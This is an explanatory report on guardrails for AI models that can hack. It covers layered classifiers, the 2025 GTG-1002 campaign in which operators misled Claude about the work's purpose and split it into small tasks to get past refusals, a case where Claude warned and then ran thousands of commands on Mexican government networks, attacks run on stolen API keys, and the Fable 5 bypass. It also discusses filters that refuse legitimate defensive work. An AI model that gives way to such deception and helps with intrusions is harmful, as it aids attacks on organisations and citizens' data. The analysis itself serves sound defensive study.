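# Whether guardrails added after release make an AI model that can hack meaningfully safe

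## What a guardrail does, and how it differs from removing an ability

A guardrail, or safeguard, is anything meant to stop an artificial intelligence (AI) model from helping with harm. Developers train some guardrails into the model itself, so that it refuses certain requests. Others are separate programs and rules that surround the model on a company's servers. Guardrails against hacking matter more than they did a few years ago, because general-purpose models can now break into computer systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, both sell such models to the public. They rely on guardrails to prevent their use for hacking, and strengthen them when somebody finds a way past. Whether this makes a model safe depends largely on what the guardrails act on, and most act on the model's output while leaving its ability to hack intact.

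### What a cyber-capable model can do

An attack on a computer system usually runs through stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these stages the cyberattack chain. The attacker picks a target, looks for a weak point, builds a way in, and then keeps access long enough to steal or destroy something. The weak point is often a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended. An exploit is the code or input that uses the mistake to gain control. Many mistakes only crash the program, so turning a vulnerability into an exploit is a separate skill.

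AI systems can now both find vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one system working alone found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September 2026 model, reports that the model can write exploits. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a hardened browser and some common research tools, but no hints. After 29 hours the model had a working chain of exploits, though against a build that turned out to lack some of the finished product's protections. Adapting the chain to the official release took another 12 hours. In a test on the core of a hardened operating system, the model found unknown flaws and used one to raise an ordinary user's privileges, all in under 12 hours.

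An attacker who compromises one machine typically still has to collect passwords, gain higher privileges and move through other machines to reach the valuable one. To test whether an AI model can do this, experts build a cyber range, a simulated network of computers, services and flaws arranged in a sequence. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still could not reliably complete long attack sequences, but by that spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to finish one of the simulated attacks built by the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models for its government. The ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network in that they have no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm, as UK AISI notes.

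### One request through a hosted model

Suppose a stranger opens an account and asks a hosted model for a working exploit against a flaw in widely used web server software. A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, so the request goes there and only an answer comes back. The provider can therefore step in at several points.

A guardrail's response can depend on who is asking. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited use, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use; low-risk dual use; and benign use. Writing exploits counts as high-risk dual use, since security professionals do it every day in authorised tests. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), these professionals can apply for one of three access tiers with fewer blocks. They have to prove their identity, describe their work and attest to their own security controls. Individuals can get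 only the Defense Access tier. The stranger in the example hasn't applied, so the default rules hold. OpenAI also applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers higher risk.

The request then goes to an input classifier, a smaller AI system that checks it for signs of harm. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier of this kind, and when it blocks a request, the system sends the request to an older, less capable Claude model. OpenAI's first check is cruder and faster. It only checks whether the conversation touches on a sensitive subject, and if it does, a slower model judges it.

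If the request gets through, the model itself may still refuse it. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones, but leaves its underlying knowledge and skill in place. Disguised requests are the weak point, because developers need examples of a trick before they can train against it. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as a game of cat and mouse. A prompt that gets past the guardrails is called a jailbreak. Developers most fear universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that unblock a whole class of harmful tasks.

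Providers also check what the model produces, because a request's harmful purpose may become clear only in the answer. OpenAI trains classifiers to monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful material is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The text then resumes or stops for good.

The last layer is log review, which happens after the fact. According to OpenAI's threat analysis, a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into one harmful project. A classifier that judges a single exchange is unlikely to catch this. Reviewers who look at weeks of logs have a better chance and can ban the account, but by then the user already has the answers. Because reviewers need stored logs, Anthropic's verification programme requires data retention by default.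 The guardrails around a hosted model can also depend on whose servers it runs on. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that rents out Claude models, Anthropic's programme is closed to most customers because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags.

Developers call this stacking of layers defence in depth. If, for illustration, two layers each miss one harmful request in ten, together they miss only one in a hundred when their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten when the same disguises get past both. People searching for a universal jailbreak are looking for a disguise that gets past every layer. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its biology classifiers to make shared misses less likely.

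### What a developer can add after release

Account rules, classifiers and log review are outside the model, so a host can add or change them at any time. Improving refusals takes more work because the developer has to train the model further and then replace the deployed version. Either way, the change applies to all later use of the service. In June 2026 Anthropic trained an extra classifier for Fable 5 within about two weeks of learning about a bypass (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), and users could not keep the earlier setup.

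A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training. If a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can download and run a copy of the model, with no account checks, no separate classifier and no log for the developer to read. The copy keeps its refusal training, but whoever has the weights can retrain it on harmful examples, and Bengio and colleagues cite many studies in which this removed the refusals.

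The developer also cannot take back a model once its weights are published. Websites can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but anyone who saved or reposted the weights still has them. The developer can publish a safer version and hope that people switch. Some developers also host the models whose weights they publish, but a new filter on the hosted service constrains only attackers who do not download the weights. Stolen weights would pose the same problem, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

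### Declining to write an exploit, and being unable to

If two models receive the stranger's request, one might say it cannot help, while the other tries and produces code that does nothing useful. A tester who counts only successful attacks would give them the same score, because neither supplied an exploit.

The first model's ability has been suppressed, which means the developer has made the model less likely to show an ability it still has. A jailbreak, a change in access settings or a little retraining may therefore be enough to get a good exploit out of it. The second model lacks the ability, so an attacker would have to teach it. Capability removal, in the strict sense, means that regaining the ability takes about as much effort as learning it from scratch. The definition is based on effort because anyone with enough data and computing power can train a model to hack.

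OpenAI's figures for Astra show how much a model's behaviour can differ from its ability. By default, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is usable. With Daybreak Blue, the company's access programme for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 5% by default and 90% with Daybreak Blue. Astra was the more capable model but looked less capable in its default setting, because the 2.4% measures its guardrails rather than its skill. Anthropic also offers one underlying model with different guardrails. It sells Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer guardrails, to a small group of trusted partners.

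Removing an ability requires changing what the model has learned. One approach is data filtering, which leaves material on a subject out of the original training and so can't be added after release. The other is unlearning, which is further training meant to erase what a model already knows. A host could do this after release, but only to its own copy. Both approaches need a relearning test, in which researchers retrain the model and measure how quickly the ability returns. So far, it has often returned quickly after unlearning in particular.

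Some models fall between these two approaches. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic intentionally kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of its model Claude Opus 5. The company still screens every request to that model for cyber risk, presumably because it expects the model to have considerable hacking skill anyway.

### Why hacking is hard to fence off

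That expectation is reasonable because hacking is mostly programming. Finding a vulnerability involves reading code closely and asking what happens when the input isn't what the programmer expected, and so does debugging. Working through a network takes patience, planning and skill with ordinary administrative tools. The news site The Decoder reported that UK AISI regards the hacking ability of recent models as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Developers are working hard to improve all three for commercial reasons unrelated to hacking.

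This makes filtering harder than it is in virology, for example, where a developer can leave out a recognisable body of literature without much damage to the model's other abilities. Bengio and colleagues note that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Exploit writing looks more like a narrow behaviour that depends on a very broad domain, and a model trained without that domain could not serve as a coding assistant.

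The other difficulty is dual use, meaning that the same work serves defenders and attackers. Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it or patch it, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading AI companies support, explains in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The company's own tester and an intruder who stole the code could send that request in identical words.

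A guardrail that judges requests by their wording will block some legitimate requests and allow some harmful ones. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), researchers analysed 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security-sensitive terms, even though the organisers had sanctioned the work and the students were there to defend. Asking users to state their purpose does not help much, because an attacker can easily claim to be a defender. Account checks are meant to replace that claim with something harder to fake.

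When developers cannot verify a user, they have to choose whether to risk blocking more harmless requests or allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests the safety margin. A wider margin stops more disguised attacks but also obstructs more honest programmers. The company made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, though among searches for vulnerabilities it tried to block only those for flaws that other widely available models would miss. A test that counted only refusals would reward a model that refuses everything, so benchmarks such as *CyberDualEval* (2026) score both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) concedes that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all misuse without severely harming defensive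 work.

### Two standards of safety

People who call a model "safe" after a new guardrail may mean different things. In the stricter sense, a model is *completely safe* if no attacker can get the harmful help from it. A single successful attack disproves the claim, even after thousands of failed attempts. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims to meet this standard. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on current methods.

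A model is *meaningfully safe* if its guardrails materially reduce expected harm, counting only the harm that attackers could not have done anyway. For a given type of attack, one can write the added harm roughly as

*added harm ≈ N × p × (h − h₀)*

where *N* is the number of serious attempts to misuse the model, *p* the chance that an attempt gets past the guardrails, *h* the expected harm from an attacker who has the model's help, and *h₀* the harm the same attacker would do with other tools. Guardrails lower *p*. They may also lower *N*, if breaking them is so tedious that attackers give up. They have no effect on *h₀*.

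Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks includes the difference *h − h₀*, which it calls capability gain. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021 would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could have found it then. The same jailbreak would rate zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

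The comparison with other tools can change within months. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that lag held, a guardrail on a leading hosted model would delay attackers willing to download an open-weight model by roughly that long. But UK AISI cautions that the finding does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

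The second standard is easier to meet than the first, but a high average blocking rate is weak evidence of meeting it, because some attackers are more dangerous than others. If a filter stops every amateur but lets one skilled group through, *p* can look tiny across all attempts while most of the harm remains. Developers can also abuse the choice of baseline. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable beside what was already available. A developer who always compares a new model with last month's rivals could report almost no added harm each time while the total kept rising. Anyone who claims that a model is meaningfully safe should therefore specify which attackers they considered, what tools those attackers already have, and the date of the comparison.

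## The 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the group, which the company calls GTG-1002 and links to the Chinese state. The group got Claude to do most of the work of breaking into companies and government agencies, although Claude had been trained to refuse such requests. This is one of the more detailed public accounts of guardrails failing against a capable attacker, though nearly all of the detail comes from Anthropic.

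### How the group used Claude Code

Claude Code is a product for programmers in which Claude writes and runs code largely by itself. The operators built software around it that assigned tasks, tracked progress and connected Claude to security tools such as network scanners and password crackers. Most of these tools were free programs that legitimate testers also use. To get past Claude's refusals, the operators misled it about the purpose of the work and split the work into small tasks.

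The operators chose the targets, which included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Claude then surveyed each target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits. When an exploit worked, Claude collected passwords, moved to other machines and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, people had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per intrusion campaign. They approved the step from surveying to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

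Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, gave Congress a preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. His sworn testimony from December 2025 appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Most of the attempted break-ins failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successes but did not give a number or name the victims. Some news stories reported 30 breaches, confusing the number of targets with the number of successes. Claude's errors also slowed the group. It produced passwords that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check everything it claimed to have found. These errors gave the targets some protection, but nobody designed them as a guardrail, and a more accurate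 model would not provide that protection.

### Why each request looked harmless

System administrators and hired testers scan networks, check passwords and query databases every day, and they vastly outnumber attackers, so one such request is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are three times as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the odds that the account is malicious are still only about 3 in 10,000, so a filter that blocked it would almost always block an honest user. If the account sends ten such requests, and each counts as independent evidence, the odds rise to 3¹⁰ in 10,000, or about six to one that it belongs to an attacker. Real evidence builds up more slowly, because one user's requests are related and a hired tester works through much the same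 steps as an intruder. Still, someone who can see the whole history may spot an attack that a filter judging one request at a time would miss.

The usage history contained several clues. At the campaign's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, and targeted many unrelated organisations at once. Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model was analysing stolen files. According to Graham, the operators also kept Chinese office hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Their schedule is better evidence of who they were than of what they were doing, but it too is visible only over days or weeks.

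Reviewing each account separately would not have been enough either. Graham testified that the attackers used many accounts, each running separate instances of Claude on parts of the attacks. The parts often seemed benign and were recognisable as an attack only when put together. A provider therefore has to work out which accounts are linked before it can see the attack, and the group had routed its traffic through a network designed to hide those links.

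Later research at Anthropic supports the point about patterns. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and classified their activity using a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The typical account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used 30, about as many as dozens of accounts rated medium risk, yet it received the highest possible risk score. It differed in how its framework chained ordinary techniques together and let Claude carry them out. Anthropic's own researchers devised the risk score, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that a list of forbidden techniques would not have singled out the most dangerous group.

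### From detection to bans

Graham told the committee that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. An automated system flagged the activity, and human investigators spent the next ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. Some of the group's accounts may therefore have kept working for more than three weeks after the first confirmed attack. During those ten days Anthropic also notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It shared technical traces of the attack with partners, including other AI developers, so they could look for similar activity on their own services.

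Anthropic then improved its cyber classifiers and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks early and on better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026, the company's most capable models had filters that block prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware, as they arrive. The company was also developing signals to detect misuse that unfolds over many steps.

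None of this made Claude less able to hack, and Anthropic did not intend it to. The company argues that defenders need the same abilities, and its investigators used Claude to analyze the data from this attack.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Security researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's account of the campaign. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, which reports on hacking campaigns normally include so that other organisations can search for them in their own systems. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared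 indicators privately with firms and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. That may have helped those organisations, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's word.

Klein largely conceded a second criticism, that the campaign was less autonomous than it sounded. He told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic" and that the hardest part was building the framework, which people did. The 80–90% figure covers tactical work, so it presumably leaves out most of that preparation. Anthropic also corrected its summary a day after publishing it. The first version put the attack's peak speed at thousands of requests per second, but the requests had often come at several per second.

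Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. Without knowing that, nobody can say how much of the harm came from the failure of Claude's guardrails and how much would have happened anyway. Graham's ten-person estimate comes closest to an answer. He also acknowledged that the hackers used no fundamentally new attack techniques, so the gain from AI seems to have been in speed and scale.

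Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused the company of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Some commentators wondered why Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American service. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought the hackers might have wanted to be seen.

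An AI company can benefit from making its model sound powerful, so the autonomy figures should be treated with caution. It has much less to gain from admitting that attackers used prompts to get around its model's refusals. The criticisms do not refute that admission, which is the part relevant to guardrails.

### The theft of Mexican government data

Another case surfaced within months, in February 2026, when the Israeli startup Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to find vulnerabilities in Mexican government networks, write code to exploit them and automate the theft of data. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes the stolen data as a huge trove of tax and voter information.

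In a follow-up technical report in April, Gambit's researchers attributed the campaign to a small group that had breached nine federal and state agencies between December 2025 and mid-February 2026. They counted 195 million identities and tax records and 15.5 million vehicle records among the stolen data, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*. The first figure exceeds Mexico's population, so it presumably includes duplicates or people who have died.

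The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, quotes a news report that Claude initially warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Refusal training that produces a warning but gives way when the user persists does little more than delay the attacker.

Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. An outside firm's role suggests that Anthropic's own monitoring worked less well here than against GTG-1002. If Gambit's dates are right, the attackers were active for about two and a half months, starting weeks after Anthropic announced its improved classifiers.

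They also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Monitoring by any single company is limited because each provider sees only the requests sent to its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published the same week as Gambit's first findings, notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Unless the providers share information, each may see only part of such a campaign.

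### Whether attackers still succeed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole mail from at least eight. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. They also took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

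In the most striking case, one French-speaking activist attacked political parties, media outlets and think tanks in Europe, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. GTG-1002 appears to have had a lower success rate despite state backing, but the two rates aren't really comparable because the activist's targets were probably less well defended. Anthropic concludes that the way of working it documented in November 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

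Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it does not report how many similar attempts its guardrails stopped. The cases therefore show that attackers can get past the guardrails, but not how likely they are to succeed. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

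All the hacking cases in the September report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and notes that they have extra safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable 5 had been on sale only since June, Mythos 5 was open only to selected partners, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

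OpenAI's threat reports contain less about hacking. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) judged that attackers were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) deal with scams, the targeting of individuals and covert influence campaigns. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two Chinese propaganda efforts. Neither 2026 report includes a network intrusion, but given Gambit's evidence about GPT-4.1, that doesn't mean none took place.

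### How far monitoring limits the damage

Monitoring works best when an account belongs to the person using it. Attackers get around monitoring by stealing API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use a hosted model. Their requests then appear to come from a legitimate customer and mix with that customer's normal traffic, so checking the customer's identity doesn't help much. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

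The other problem is the speed of attacks. One of the ShinyHunters breaches went from first access to bulk theft within hours, and in another the attacker used a single stolen credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A provider that needs days to recognise a campaign probably can't protect the first victim, though it can protect later ones.

Monitoring limited GTG-1002's misuse of Claude after the guardrails had failed to prevent it. The bans took away the group's accounts while it was still working through its targets, and the warnings gave those targets a chance to respond. The number of intrusions this prevented is uncertain because most of the attempts failed anyway, some perhaps because of Claude's errors or the targets' own defences. The bans also could not undo the intrusions that had succeeded. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed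 its access to the victims' systems to other teams for longer-term spying, and only the victims could shut those teams out.

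## Claude Fable 5: a bypass, a new filter and a relaunch

Anthropic responded to GTG-1002 partly by building better classifiers. In April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skill, offering it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend critical software. By June it trusted its classifiers enough to release Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class open to everyone, which went on sale on 9 June. Anthropic left the model's hacking ability intact and relied mainly on the classifiers to keep the public from using it. Amazon researchers soon found a way past them, and the US government put the model under export controls. Anthropic took it offline for almost three weeks while it trained another classifier.

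### One model in two forms

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different guardrails, so tests of Mythos 5 show what the filters on Fable 5 have to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a test in which models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits, with some of the browser's defences missing. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable Claude model on general sale.

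Opus 4.8, an older model, also answers blocked requests in Anthropic's apps, which notify the user of the switch. Developers who reach Fable 5 through their own software get an error by default but can opt into the same fallback. An attacker whose request is blocked can still get whatever help Opus 4.8 will give. Anthropic presumably tolerates this because anyone could already use that model.

Like OpenAI's, the screening has two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. To train the separate model, Anthropic collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it feared most, and added attacks from its own automated attackers. It weighted the data toward long tasks in which an AI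 model uses tools by itself, because these make widespread abuse possible.

Anthropic also now keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and traffic through other companies' clouds, so that investigators can look for attacks spread over many requests.

In Anthropic's test of exploit writing against Chrome's JavaScript engine, the Fable 5 filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Nobody was trying to evade the filters. The flags came after 27 turns on average, so the model may have done a fair amount of preliminary work by then.

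### What the filters should block

After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list of what falls under each of its four categories of cyber use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised break-in tests, moving through a network, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
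| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, incident response, log analysis, security training | Allow |

Searches for vulnerabilities are the hardest requests to classify, because their place in the table depends on whether another model could find the same flaw. Nobody can be sure of that for an unknown flaw until somebody has found it, so a filter can only estimate this from the request. Anthropic handled the uncertainty with its wide safety margin, which also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that shifts the filter's boundary slightly will let through requests inside the margin, but not exploit writing, which is further from the boundary.

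The filters also interrupt honest users. Anthropic reported at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as hacking. The burden on people who work in security is heavier than that average suggests. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics, according to an article on longform.social. Anthropic classes incident response as benign, so at least some of that rerouting was a mistake by the company's own definitions.

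### The evidence at launch

Anthropic's best-known result from the launch was that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for the weaknesses they find, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of that effort went into a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with Anthropic, in which people attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with filters similar to Fable 5's. They made about 100,000 attempts and succeeded on two tasks, both among the simpler ones. Over roughly 1,000 hours, that averages about 36 seconds per attempt, so most attempts were probably quick. A smaller private contest targeted Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded.

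Anthropic acknowledges that these contests had limits. Participants could not connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The private contest was also short, and its identity checks reduced the number of participants. The results are good evidence that the filters stop casual attackers, but weaker evidence that they stop skilled attackers who have time and automated tools.

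Professional testers with more freedom got further. Within a few hours, UK AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes lead the model through several steps of a malicious task but could not reliably get it to finish a long one. They were still improving the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. UK AISI cautioned that the time it needed doesn't measure the strength of the filters, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch announcement that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak.

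Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, also had some success. It spent five days adapting a jailbreak it had developed against an earlier version of the filters, then got the Opus 4.8 stand-in to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Its other successes were on simpler tasks and did not carry over to new tasks. Two other companies failed. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware, while ALICE noticed that the filters handled borderline requests inconsistently but could not complete any of its assigned tasks.

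In one of the more impressive launch results, an unnamed partner tried 30 published jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with no harmful requests. UK AISI built its own jailbreaks and got answers to single questions the same day. The partner's result looks weaker by comparison, because a developer can train against published techniques.

Anthropic also used an automated attacker that could retry and rewind over as many as 400 turns. It completed 5% of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their normal filters. This is a large improvement, and it reflects blocking rather than a lack of skill, because Anthropic chose tasks that older models could usually do. But many of the tasks were very simple, and an attacker can misuse the fallback model, Opus 4.8, much more easily.

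Anthropic expected only that the filters would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It hoped that any remaining jailbreak would take enough time and resources for the company to notice before anyone used it widely. The launch results were consistent with this, but only narrowly.

### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 was available to the public for three days before the suspension, and by the end of June Anthropic was already responding to claims that people had got past its filters. Anthropic said all the jailbreaks reported by then were minor. It said they worked on requests inside the safety margin or in the ambiguous area just beyond it, and that none was universal.

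One of those reports came from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of the report, and on Friday 12 June it applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The order, which took effect immediately, required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using the models, both in the United States and abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the American defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in critical software.

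Over the next two weeks the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a classifier to block the behaviour described in the report. Mythos 5, the version with fewer guardrails, returned first. On 26 June the government approved a set of US organisations to use it again. The controls on both models ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, initially on Anthropic's own services.

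### How serious the bypass was

The administration treated the bypass as a serious risk. It restricted two commercial products three days after their launch, leaving no time for an orderly withdrawal. More broadly, it demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass.

Anthropic based its defence on a comparison with other models. It found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. If so, the Amazon researchers had obtained nothing that an attacker could not get elsewhere, and the capability gain was close to zero.

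The comparison is persuasive about the particular flaws in the report but less informative about the technique. A flaw that Haiku can exploit is an easy one, and success with easy flaws does not show whether the technique would also have drawn out the difficult discoveries that only a Mythos-class model can make. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no such abilities, but the tests it described mainly support the narrower claim about the reported flaws. The exploit demonstration also looks like a real but harmless failure of Fable 5's filters, which should block exploit development.

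Anthropic had privately shared the Amazon paper with Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, and asked for her opinion. She believed that she was the only outside expert to have read it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she founded, she went further than Anthropic and denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail at all. They had tested the models on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped with ordinary defensive work on it. The researchers then needed several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs.

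Moussouris considered this the most valuable thing a model can do for security. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. To repair a flaw, a model has to recognise it, and a good test of the repair has to show that the old attack no longer works. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would make the model worse at defence. She also expected foreign and open-weight models, which American export controls cannot reach, to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months.

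Her view of export controls came from experience. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among governments on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly that they also covered disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

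She makes a strong case that a model can't lose this ability and still repair code well. Her argument doesn't settle whether everyone should have access to it, because an intruder with stolen code could ask for the same repairs, and account checks might screen out some intruders. Her prediction about the drawbacks soon proved right.

### What the new filter fixed

Anthropic reported that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. It added that when the technique does get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The trade press article *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also limited the 99% figure to this technique, which had prompted the export controls.

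The figure of over 99% measures whether the repair worked, and it is a good result for that purpose. It can't be used to estimate how many other techniques work, because Anthropic trained the classifier with this one in mind. The new filter might or might not catch a jailbreak that uses a different disguise. The work of UK AISI, Trajectory Labs and the other testers is still better evidence about other techniques, though most of it predates the repair.

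Even for the reported technique, the share of attackers stopped by a filter that blocks 99% of requests depends on how often each attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The real risk is probably lower, because attempts with the same technique tend to fail for the same reason, a long run of blocked requests may attract a reviewer, and Anthropic considers the answers that get through to be of little use.

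But the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic acknowledged without giving a number. Debugging is in the benign category, so the fix made the filters flag more of the work they were supposed to leave alone, much as Moussouris had warned.

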